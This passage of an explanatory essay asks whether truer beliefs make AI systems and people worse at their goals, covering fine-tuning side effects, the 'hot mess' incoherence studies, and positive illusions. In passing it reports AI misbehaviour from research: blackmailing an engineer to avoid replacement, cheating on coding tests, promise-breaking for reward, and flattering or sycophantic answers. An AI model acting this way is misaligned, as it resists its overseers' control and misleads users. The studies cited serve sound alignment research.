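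Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from training models on documents about Claude's constitution (the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in a test where an AI can avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less.

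The later training may explain why Anthropic's effect lasted and OpenAI's faded. Anthropic followed the documents with training that rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. It is also unclear how far the documents changed the models' own aims. Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked a model what Claude thinks than when they asked what it thinks itself, which suggests it had learned some of the constitution as facts about a character.

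### What new facts do to old ones

The experiments with documents concern statements about AI. Teaching a network ordinary facts, such as which country a town is in, can have the different side effect of making it lose other things it knew. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, drew attention to this problem in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Gekhman's team found that the more new facts the examples contained, the more the model tended to make things up.

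*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect and traced its cause. The team trained a small model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't. Its accuracy on other familiar questions rose to 93 per cent as it learned the format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the team left out the unfamiliar questions, accuracy stayed high.

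One possible cause is that the model ran out of room, like the one that could store only eight facts about shops and roads. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of up to a million imaginary places. When the names were random identifiers, the model lost at most 4 percentage points of accuracy on real cities, even after a million new facts. When the names were built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, it lost 39 points. Running out of room would have caused similar losses in both cases.

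The cause seems to be interference between similar names. Kaplan and colleagues model the network's memory as a table in which each new fact changes the scores of old answers:

Δs = η × a × ρ

Here, Δs is the change in the score of a possible answer to an old question, η is the size of the training step, a is how strongly the new fact pushes towards that answer, and ρ is the overlap between the network's representations of the two names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the network represents the two names similarly. The table shows the results for 10,000 imaginary places and four kinds of name.

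| Names of the imaginary places | Average similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real cities |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Pieces of real names, two replaced at random | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Pieces of real names, one replaced at random | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The team measured the similarities before any fine-tuning, so an engineer could predict which new facts would do the most damage.

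Researchers have found similar damage from model editing, which changes selected weights to replace one fact with another. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that editing even a few parameters could make a model much worse at tasks such as summarising and answering questions. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reported that after thousands of edits a model can't retain even the edited facts.

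Some editing methods from 2026 avoid most of the harm. In *SCAN* (2026), two older methods, MEMIT and RECT, brought a model's accuracy on general tests close to zero after 2,000 edits, while the new method preserved it through 3,000. In *ManiEdit* (2026), RECT caused a similar collapse after only 100 edits, while the new method kept accuracy on three language tests within 1 to 2 per cent of the original over 500 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores the edited facts in a separate memory, and the model kept over 96 per cent of its general score after 5,000 edits, though it lost more on one of the six tests. In *FisherEdit* (2026), the model's error in predicting ordinary text rose only slightly between 200 and 1,000 edits.

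Each of these papers compares its own method with rivals, and RECT's collapse at such different points shows that the results depend heavily on the test. Still, a method that makes thousands of changes with little damage shows that the damage isn't inevitable. The damage also doesn't require the new information to be true, since *EngramEdit* and *FisherEdit* tested their methods on CounterFact, a standard set of edits that replace true facts with false ones.

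### When training for an aim lowers accuracy

Because a network's aims and beliefs share weights, training that changes its aims can also change its beliefs. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models trained to sound warmer made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Training for approval can have a milder version of this effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate.

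Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, gives an example from a commercial model. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they said they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI.

None of these results shows that the models lost knowledge. A warm model may still have the right answer stored but give a more comforting one, as a doctor might reassure a frightened patient despite knowing that the test results are bad. In that case, the training changed the model's answers but not its stored knowledge.

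### Ways of adding knowledge without the damage

*MedKIT* (2026) compared several ways of giving language models new medical facts. Editing the weights substantially damaged the models' general abilities, and further training damaged them less. Putting the facts in the prompt, or letting the model look them up, did almost no damage. Those two methods leave the weights unchanged, so the damage came from how the other methods stored the facts, not from the facts themselves.

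Changing the weights needn't do much damage either. Kaplan and colleagues used a method called self-distillation, which adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

Total loss = loss on the new examples + λ × difference from the earlier model's answers

The earlier model is a copy saved before training on the new facts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the model learned almost as many new facts as without it, but its accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 percentage points instead of 15. A penalty on how far the weights moved didn't work nearly as well. The weights can change a lot without harm, as long as the answers to old questions stay the same.

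The team also tried the method on ordinary instruction-following training. The table shows how often a language-model judge rated the trained model's answers better, and how many old facts the trained model got right. The two measurements come from different points in the same training runs.

| Training | Answers preferred | Old facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
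| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Fine-tuning of the attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more useful but slightly less accurate. Self-distillation avoided this apparent trade-off and improved both. Training only the attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, also improved both, though in the earlier experiment it had prevented the model from learning new facts.

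Mixing in old data is another common precaution, for the reason the delivery example suggests. Baines and colleagues used equal amounts of old data and new documents. Tice and colleagues did the same in a version of their experiment that added the documents at the end of training. That model still scored about 2 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability. OpenAI mixed in no old data and found no significant loss after its reasoning training. None of these experiments compared the same training with and without old data, so they can't show how much the precaution helps.

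Engineers can also build networks whose knowledge is easier to separate from the rest. *EngramEdit*'s separate memory is one example, and Anthropic describes a way to confine certain knowledge to modules that can be switched on or off. These designs bring a network a little closer to Carlsmith's clean kind, although they isolate only the knowledge and don't control where in the network training puts the goal.

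Statements about AI behaviour change what a model does by informing it, so no method of storage can remove their effect. Hu and colleagues used fictional documents, but an accurate report that recent models often cheat on coding tests might also make a model cheat more. This is the most likely way for a true belief to make an AI system behave worse without damaging anything else it knows. But it need not make the system worse at pursuing its own goal. The o3 snapshots that broke their promises were doing what they believed would earn reward. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the most effective documents often described an AI that considers the harmful action and then rejects it, so the model learned about bad behaviour along with a reason to avoid it.

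## Whether more capable models pursue goals less consistently

An agent could keep its goal, learn more about the world and still do worse if it pursued the goal less consistently. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Google Brain, proposed the "hot mess" hypothesis, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Behaviour is coherent in this sense if it serves one consistent set of goals.

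Sohl-Dickstein was responding to a well-known argument that a superintelligent AI could pursue a slightly wrong goal so single-mindedly that it causes a disaster. He pointed out that humans seem to be the smartest animals, yet they sabotage their own plans and keep changing what they want. When language models misbehave, they rarely seem to be pursuing some other goal, and a small change in the wording of a request can change what they do. He also suspected that, in general, acting only in the service of one goal is a severe constraint that becomes harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

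### The survey

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea on 14 acquaintances, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, including one who had written a list, ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and nobody ranked the entries by both qualities.

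The rankers judged intelligence by what an entity can do, ignoring how well it uses that ability. The question about coherence had three versions: how well a single fixed goal explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself.

Living creatures ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and the same was true of institutions and machine learning models. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a forum commentary, describes the correlation as strong for creatures and models and moderate for institutions.

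The survey measured the opinions of a small group, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. The rankers mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have had trouble recognising the aims of more intelligent creatures, so a sea anemone might seem more coherent than a crow only because people understand more of what it does.

The three versions of the question also mix having several goals with failing to pursue a goal. Someone with five hobbies has no single goal that explains her week, but she may pursue each hobby very well. She is not clearly failing to pursue a goal, unlike someone who undermines himself by making the same resolution every January and abandoning it every February. A commenter on the hypothesis thinks Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable.

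Even a real loss of coherence doesn't necessarily make an agent less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that effectiveness is roughly an agent's total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. If ability grows from 10 to 20 while the coherent share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, effectiveness rises from 8 to 12. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* makes a similar point about the US Congress, which ranked among the least coherent institutions. If Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, its internal disagreements wouldn't make it harmless.

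### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Their team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error that stays the same each time, and variance comes from errors that differ from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is variance's share of the total:

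Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose a journey takes 30 minutes, and two models estimate the time again and again. Each model gives one of two answers, equally often.

| | Answers (minutes) | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 38 or 42 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 4% |
| Larger model | 30 or 32 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The larger model has less bias and less variance, and even its worse answer is closer to the truth than the smaller model's better one. Its incoherence is higher only because its bias has shrunk more than its variance. Incoherence can therefore rise even when a model gets much better at the task.

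### Longer reasoning

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which were current in the summer of 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The team collected at least 30 attempts at each.

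The paper's most consistent finding is that errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer and on repairs where they took more actions. But harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same science question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A long chain of reasoning can make a plausible case for more of the possible answers than a short one can, so the pattern might be a property of the questions rather than the models. Another result also suggests that length isn't the cause, since a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model tested except Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain may instead be a sign that the model was already unsure.

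Averaging several answers from o4-mini also helped, because the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. This doesn't help an agent whose actions can't be undone, such as sending emails, because it can't take an action several times and average the results.

### Larger models

The results on model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models' errors were less incoherent on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest questions. Accuracy improved with size throughout.

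The paper's abstract emphasised that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". In a forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that coherence stayed the same or increased in most of the experiments on size. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent in a later version of their summary.

The rise on hard questions may also come from the way the team measured incoherence. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that on multiple-choice questions the measure is roughly this ratio:

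Incoherence ≈ answers that differ from the model's most common answer / wrong answers

Suppose a small model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right eight times and gives the same wrong answer to the second every time. Two of its answers differ from its usual ones and 12 are wrong, so its incoherence is 2/12, or about 17 per cent. A larger model gets the first question right nine times and the second right every time. Its one wrong answer is also the only one that differs from its usual answers, so its incoherence is 1/1, or 100 per cent, even though it changes its answer less often and gets 19 out of 20 right.

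Graham and colleagues then applied four ordinary measures of consistency to the original data, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, the largest model in each of the three families was more consistent than the smallest on all four measures, which is the opposite of what the hot mess hypothesis predicts. Some of this follows from accuracy, because a model that finds the one right answer more often will also give the same answer more often.

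### Networks trained to imitate an optimiser

An agent can miss its target because it has learned the wrong objective or because it pursues the right one unreliably. Hägele and colleagues studied which problem shrinks faster as models grow. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by taking small steps downhill, and trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the program's next step. In the test, each network took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

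Larger networks predicted the steps better and ended closer to the lowest point. Bias and variance both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell much faster, so incoherence rose. The paper concludes that the networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The experiment doesn't separate the two that cleanly. Every network learned from a program with the same, correct objective. RobertM argues that the small networks missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, and that this is different from having another aim.

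The networks also always chose the most likely continuation, so a network restarted from the same point would have taken the same path. The variance therefore comes from differences between starting points. Suppose a network always stops a metre north of the lowest point when it starts to the north, and a metre south when it starts to the south. If half the starts are on each side, the average finish is at the lowest point, so the bias is zero and all the error counts as variance, even though the network would repeat each error from the same start.

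The networks got better at reaching the target as their predictions improved. This direct result is more informative than the ratio about whether better beliefs harm goal pursuit.

### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

RobertM's main complaint is that the share of error due to variance isn't what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent by this measure, and RobertM says a rock is too. A very capable system could make almost no errors and still score as highly incoherent if those few errors were mostly due to variance. RobertM sees no reason to think such a system would be safe.

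In reply, the researchers accept the point about the broken model, but say that a rock has no score until someone specifies what it is supposed to achieve. They expect models to get better at reaching their targets, and aim to measure only what the remaining failures look like. They would still prefer a system whose failures are mostly variance, because it would be less likely to pursue the same unintended goal from one attempt to the next. They also agree that the word "coherence" caused confusion. They changed the paper's term to "error-incoherence" and toned down the accompanying blog post.

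The score also depends on whose goal defines an error. Delivery software that always leaves parcels at the corner makes no error if the target is scans, but its error is all bias if the target is parcels that reach customers. Hägele and colleagues accept that such bias could come to dominate in capable models with badly specified goals, but they couldn't test for it because their tasks had clear right answers.

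Variation isn't always a failure. A good rock-paper-scissors player varies her moves on purpose. A model may also vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. Graham and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o chose the neutral option in every comparison that offered one.

### Consistent values

Multiple-choice questions about science reveal little about a model's goals. Research on models' preferences reveals more, but Graham and colleagues report that its results conflict. Mazeika and colleagues gave models thousands of choices between two outcomes and found that larger models' choices fit a single ranking better. Ajayi and colleagues, however, found that these rankings no longer hold when the options change slightly. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, yet models at every level of ability often don't.

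Graham and colleagues tried to exclude ambiguity and indifference by writing 175 questions with high stakes or clear answers. One was whether someone who finds a wallet may keep the cash and post the wallet back to its owner. The researchers asked 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic each question 20 times, and used another model to count the incompatible positions. The average was only about 1.06 per question. They don't take this as proof of coherence, since they chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse.

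Models further trained on a narrow set of examples contradicted themselves much more. One that had learned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions. It had also become worse at mathematics, so its contradictions might reflect lost ability. But another model, trained on harmless-looking answers that together matched the life of Adolf Hitler, lost no mathematical ability and still contradicted itself. It was as likely to say that the user was Hitler as to say that it was. Training on a few facts can disturb much else because a network's facts and motives share weights. However, the facts about Hitler didn't make the model's beliefs about itself more accurate.

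### More intelligence or better beliefs?

None of these studies taught a model something true and then checked whether it pursued its goal less consistently. Larger models know more, but they also reason better and handle longer tasks. The survey's question was about capability. The finding on longer reasoning comes from comparing attempts by the same model, with the same stored knowledge.

The total variance also combines failures with different causes. A coding agent may read at the start that it must not delete a database, then forget this after hours of work. Another may never check whether the database is in use. A third may know everything relevant but weigh two conflicting instructions differently each time. Better information when they decide would help the first two agents but probably not the third. Hägele and colleagues didn't measure how common each kind of failure was.

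New knowledge can make someone less coherent. A commenter on RobertM's post gives the example of a student who learns some theorems from a mathematics textbook well enough to do the exercises, but doesn't see how they relate to the rest of mathematics or when else to use them. She can solve problems she couldn't solve before, but her knowledge is less unified and she misses chances to apply it.

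## People who seem to do better with flattering or hopeful beliefs

Knowledge can also discourage people. In a comment on *Epistemic and Instrumental Tradeoffs*, a LessWrong member describes using PredictionBook, a website for recording forecasts, to predict which daily, weekly, monthly and yearly goals they would achieve. Within half a year, the writer had almost stopped making over-optimistic business plans. After their first son was born, the writer began to fall behind on goals and forecast that several important projects would probably fail. They lost the motivation to work on those projects, failed at more goals as a result, and recovered only a few weeks before writing the comment.

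The general argument behind this story is that difficult goals take effort, and people try harder when they expect to succeed. Most people overestimate their chances, so a more accurate estimate will usually be lower. They will then try less hard and achieve less.

The story is weak evidence, as the writer admits ("N=1"). A newborn takes time and sleep, and repeated failure is discouraging even if no one bases a forecast on it.

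### Positive illusions

In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most mentally healthy people have three positive illusions. They think too highly of themselves, overestimate their control over events and expect too much of the future. Taylor and Brown thought that these illusions make people happier, more popular and more successful at what they attempt.

*Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) combined 299 samples with a total of 126,916 people. People who thought too highly of themselves reported being happier and less depressed, with a correlation of 0.18, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences between people. Many of the studies used questionnaires that don't separate inflated self-views from justified ones, but the correlation was almost the same (0.20) in the 25 studies that compared people's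 self-ratings with test results or other people's ratings.

Happy people might also exaggerate how happy they are. But when friends, relatives or mental health experts judged the person's well-being, the correlation between inflated self-views and well-being was still positive, at 0.12. In ten studies that followed people over time, those with inflated self-views tended to be better off later than their earlier well-being would predict. This makes it less likely that happiness simply produces flattering beliefs, but something else, such as a supportive family, could produce both.

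These studies measured how people felt, and Dufner and colleagues also looked at what others thought of those people, but none of the studies measured whether people achieved their goals. An illusion may help someone whose goal is to feel good without helping someone who wants to pass an exam.

The benefit could come from the error or from the favourable self-view. *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?* (Humberg, Dufner and colleagues, 2019) compared these explanations using five studies of 2,823 people, who rated their own reasoning or vocabulary and took tests of it. How highly people rated themselves predicted most measures of adjustment better than how far they overrated themselves. On this evidence, two students who both rate their vocabulary at 8 out of 10 should be about equally well adjusted, even if a test puts one at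 8 and the other at 5.

Able people can therefore have an accurate self-view and still get whatever benefit comes with a favourable one, but less able people, like the student who scored 5, face a trade-off between the two. The study also found little support for the idea that accurate self-knowledge is good for people in itself.

One of the three illusions, the illusion of control, may be less common than psychologists believed. A standard view was that merely having a choice, such as picking one's own lottery ticket, makes people feel they have some control over the result. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested this in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances.

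### Are depressed people more realistic?

If illusions keep people going, people without them should be more likely to give up. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson seemed to have found people without such illusions. In their experiment, described in The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn’t mean you’re more realistic*, students pressed a button and judged how much control it gave them over a light. Depressed students judged their control more accurately, while the others overestimated it. Psychologists call this pattern depressive realism.

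Later research has mostly weakened the case for depressive realism. A meta-analysis of 75 studies with 7,305 participants found a difference of only 0.07 standard deviations in favour of depressed people, and people with and without depression were both too positive on average. *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026) combined 151 samples with 33,043 participants and found a difference of 0.09 standard deviations in favour of people without depression. With a difference that small, about 54 per cent of people without depression judge more accurately than the average depressed person. Depressive realism was more likely in tasks about control, like the one with the light, and distorted judgement was more likely in severe clinical depression.

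In 2022, Amelia Dev and colleagues repeated the task with the light. They tested 246 online workers and 134 students, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* reports that online workers with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control, while symptoms didn't predict any particular bias among the students. It adds that the study may not count as a direct replication. Don Moore, one of the researchers, said the results had undermined his own belief in depressive realism (HealthDay, 2022).

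When depressed people do judge their control more accurately, it may be because they do less. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo argue in *Depressive Realism* (2009) that passive people get better evidence about whether their actions matter. Suppose the light comes on three times in four whatever anyone does. Someone who presses the button in 36 of 40 rounds sees the light follow about 27 presses, and has only four rounds to see what happens without pressing. Someone who presses it in 20 rounds sees the light about 15 times with a press and 15 times without, and can tell that the button does nothing. This explanation reverses the argument about discouragement, which needs accurate beliefs to make people less active.

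People can also be accurate merely because they are pessimistic. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* found that depressed patients were consistently more negative about their control than other people. They sometimes looked more accurate when they had no control, but largely because they had used the wrong method to judge it. Someone who always answers "no control" will be right only when they have none.

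### Experiments that change people's expectations

Hopeful students often get better marks, but ability could explain both the hope and the marks. To find out whether the hope helps, researchers have to change it at random and keep everything else the same. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, did this by giving people a short practice test and then a made-up forecast of how they would do on the real one. In most of the experiments, the forecast score was either 70 or 30 per cent. In a version based on the *Where's Waldo?* books, in which readers search crowded pictures for one character, the forecast was a rank near the top or near the bottom.

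The forecasts changed what people expected. In the online mathematics test, for example, one group expected to get 68 per cent right and the other 47 per cent. The table shows how they scored.

| Test | People tested | Score after hopeful forecast | Score after discouraging forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages from photographs | 102 | 42.7% | 39.4% |
| Mathematics, online | 203 | 45.3% | 44.0% |
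| Mathematics, in person | 109 | 54.4% | 54.0% |
| Mathematics, online, second experiment | about 200 | 38.4% | 45.0% |
| Finding Waldo | 310 | 46.4% | 44.1% |

Only the difference in the fourth row was statistically significant, and it disappeared once the researchers accounted for the practice test, on which the discouraged group had happened to do better. Other people who guessed the results expected optimism to help much more than it did. For the first online mathematics test, they predicted a gap of 12 percentage points, but the actual gap was 1.

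Optimism made people persist longer. Those who expected to be good at finding Waldo searched for 15 minutes on average, 21 per cent longer than the others' 12.4 minutes (a difference of 0.31 standard deviations). They found 5 per cent more Waldos, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Tenney and colleagues also describe a 1990 experiment in which 64 students received false feedback about their skill at a word task. The more confident students attempted more problems but didn't get more of them right.

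These experiments support the argument's claim that hope increases effort, but cast doubt on its claim that effort leads to success. However, they lasted minutes, and persistence probably matters more in a project that takes a year. The argument also depends on how hopeful people compare with accurate ones, while the experiments mostly compared people who were too hopeful with people who had heard a forecast that was too gloomy, since almost every group scored above 30 per cent.

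Optimism also affects which projects people take on. Tenney and colleagues asked participants what an investor should believe about her new business if her true chance of success was 65 per cent. Participants recommended more optimism if she needed motivation to work hard than if she was using the estimate to plan her finances. This is sensible advice if she can follow it, because an entrepreneur who is too hopeful when choosing a business can lose far more money than a little extra effort will earn. But someone who has calculated a 65 per cent chance may find it hard to believe it is 90 per cent as soon as the work starts.

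### Ignorance as a guard against giving up

Economists have worked out when the truth would do harm by discouraging people. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2001) consider a person who gives extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. She plans on Sunday to start a diet on Monday, then changes her mind when the effort is immediate and the benefit is still far away. The model builds on work by Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti.

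Let c be the cost of the effort, V the reward for success and θ the chance of success. On the day, the person counts the later reward at only a fraction β of its value. If we leave out ordinary discounting, her choices follow two different rules:

Planning ahead, she wants to try if θV > c

On the day, she does try if βθV > c

When she plans ahead, the effort and the reward are both in the future, so β reduces them equally and doesn't affect her choice. On the day, β reduces only the reward, so she gives up whenever θ is between c/V and c/(βV), even though she wanted to try when she made the plan.

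For example, Maria is thinking of applying for a $1,000 grant, and she considers the effort of applying as bad as losing $300. On the day she has to apply, she will count later rewards at half their value. She doesn't know how good her chances are, but she can find out for free.

| Chance of getting the grant | Probability that this is her chance | Average gain from applying | If she knows, does she apply? |
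|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | $600 | Yes, since half of $900 is more than $300 |
| 50% | 0.4 | $200 | No, since half of $500 is less than $300 |
| 10% | 0.1 | −$200 | No, since half of $100 is less than $300 |

If she doesn't find out, her overall chance is 66 per cent. Half of $660 is $330, which is more than $300, so she applies, and her average gain is $660 − $300 = $360. If she does find out, she applies only when her chance is 90 per cent, and her average gain is 0.5 × $600 = $300, which is $60 less than if she hadn't found out.

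Bénabou and Tirole split the value of information into a gain and a loss. Avoiding a hopeless application saves Maria 0.1 × $200 = $20, while giving up on an application worth making costs her 0.4 × $200 = $80. If she gave no extra weight to the present, she would also apply when her chance was 50 per cent, so there would be no loss and the information would be worth $20.

The truth is harmful here because Maria's ranking of the options changes. On Sunday she prefers applying with a 50 per cent chance to not applying, and on Monday she prefers the reverse. Good's theorem assumes that the agent judges outcomes by the same standard before and after learning. Maria doesn't, so it is as if one person were deciding whether to inform another. Accurate beliefs do harm in this example, but Maria isn't an agent with a fixed goal.

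Maria can gain more than she does by staying ignorant. Suppose she finds out her chances but has promised to give $60 to charity on the spot if she doesn't apply. With a 50 per cent chance, applying now feels like a loss of $50 and giving up costs $60, so she applies. With a 10 per cent chance, applying feels like a loss of $250, so she pays the $60. Her average gain is 0.5 × $600 + 0.4 × $200 − 0.1 × $60 = $374.

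Even without such a promise, the same information can help someone who starts with less hope. Suppose Maria's chance is 90 per cent with a probability of 0.2, and 50 or 10 per cent with a probability of 0.4 each. Her overall chance is 42 per cent, and she won't apply without looking. If she looks, she applies when her chance is 90 per cent and gains $120 on average. In the model, people who would otherwise not try have nothing to lose from information and should seek it out.

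Bénabou and Tirole prove in a model that if someone would rather not know their ability, anyone who starts out more confident would also rather not know, because they have more to lose. They use the model to explain why people sometimes sabotage themselves. In some experiments, people with fragile confidence chose to take a performance-impairing drug before an intelligence test. If they then did badly, the result would be weak evidence about their intelligence.

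Pessimistic beliefs can also be useful. Someone who only has to pass an exam may do better if she underrates herself, because she may stop studying if she thinks she is brilliant. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) studies a person who is tempted by something that may do harm later. Suppose smoking gives a pleasure worth 10 now and does later harm worth either 12 or 40, with equal probability. A person who counts later harm at half its value expects harm that feels like 13, so he doesn't smoke. If he learned that the harm was only 12, it would feel like 6. He would start smoking and end up 2 worse off by the standard he uses when he plans ahead.

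Such a person may stop learning even when more information is free. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that whenever this kind of ignorance is stable, it leaves the person better off at every stage than learning everything would. The proof applies to people who can't commit themselves in advance. A smoker who could commit himself to his Sunday plan would have no reason to avoid the facts.

### Overconfidence in contests

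Overconfidence can also help people and animals that have no trouble sticking to their plans. Suppose two animals find food worth 10 units. If only one claims it, that animal gets the food. If both claim it, they fight, each loses 2 units, and the stronger one gets the food. Each animal claims the food if it thinks it is the stronger.

An animal that accurately puts its chance of being stronger at 40 per cent leaves the food and gains nothing. An overconfident animal with the same strength puts its chance at 55 per cent and claims the food. The overconfident animal gains an average of 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 units if its rival always fights, and more if the rival sometimes backs down. But if fighting takes away 6 units instead of 2, the overconfident animal loses an average of 2 units against a rival that always fights.

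Evolutionary models of such contests give a similar result. Populations tend to become overconfident if the prize is large enough compared with the losses from competing, and unbiased beliefs survive only under limited conditions.

In the example, overconfidence makes up for a bad rule. Whether to fight depends on the stakes as well as on who is stronger, and the rule ignores the stakes. An animal with an accurate belief about its chance of winning could multiply that chance by the value of the food and compare the result with the cost of fighting. It would claim the food when a fight costs 2 and leave when it costs 6, while the overconfident animal would fight in both cases. An animal that can't do this calculation may still be better off overconfident, as long as the stakes it meets are usually high.

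Confidence may also impress others. Bénabou and Tirole mention the idea that people lie most convincingly when they believe their own lies. An overconfident person might then win a contest because the rival gives up, rather than because of better planning. Dufner and colleagues found some support for the idea that confidence impresses others. People who overrated their own competence or assertiveness seemed more assertive and higher in status to strangers, with a correlation of 0.25. Among people who had met them before, the correlation was 0.11 and could have been due to chance. Others also tended to see them as less warm and honest.

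### Can anyone choose a useful error?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* that nobody can rationally choose to adopt a useful error. A driver who overrates her skill will be free of worry and may not bother with a seat belt. To judge whether the peace of mind is worth the danger, she has to know how likely she is to crash, and so how well she really drives. Once she knows that, she can no longer believe otherwise. If she stays biased without finding out, she is taking a risk of unknown size.

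This is a strong objection to choosing a false belief, but Maria doesn't need one. She can decide not to look up her chances while believing, correctly, that they average 66 per cent. She does need to be right about the probabilities in the table. Suppose the last two are swapped, so that a hopeless application has a probability of 0.4 and one with a 50 per cent chance has a probability of 0.1. If she doesn't know this and applies without looking, her average gain is $240, compared with $300 if she looks. Her ignorance now costs her $60 instead of saving her $60, so Yudkowsky's warning partly applies to ignorance too.

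Another reply is that people need not choose their own errors. Evolution could have built optimism into them, as it may have done with animals that fight over food. Bénabou and Tirole doubt that this explains much human optimism, because confidence varies with the task and the time, and many people have too little of it. A bias that evolution favoured would also have suited the goals and dangers of people's ancestors, so it might encourage someone today to start a fight they gain nothing from.

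Habit may also help people keep flattering beliefs. People tend to remember their successes better than their failures, and can encourage this by dwelling on praise or avoiding reminders of criticism. But they may notice the habit. Charles Darwin found that he forgot facts that contradicted his theories more easily than facts that supported them, so he made a rule of writing down the contradictory ones at once.

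People who know they tend to forget bad news can't fully trust their good memories. Suppose Maria is equally likely to hear that her chance of winning a $1,000 grant is 90 per cent or 50 per cent, and she always forgets the bad news. If she knows this about herself, remembering no bad news leaves her with an estimate of 70 per cent, which makes applying worth $700 on average. Suppose she also counts future money at half its value when she decides whether to apply, so she treats the $700 as $350. If applying costs $300, she applies every time and gains an average of $400, compared with $300 if she remembered everything and applied only after good news. If applying costs $400, she never applies, even after good news, and gains nothing, compared with an average of $250 if she remembered everything.

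Other people can also choose the error. A coach who knows a runner's true chances can decide whether a hopeful exaggeration would help, and the runner never has to unlearn anything. Parents, teachers and managers are often in the same position. But Bénabou and Tirole point out that anyone with a stake in a person's performance has a reason to raise that person's confidence, and their interests may differ. A manager may want an employee to keep working on a project the employee would be wise to leave. If the coach praises everyone, the runner may also learn to discount the praise, just as Maria discounts her memories.

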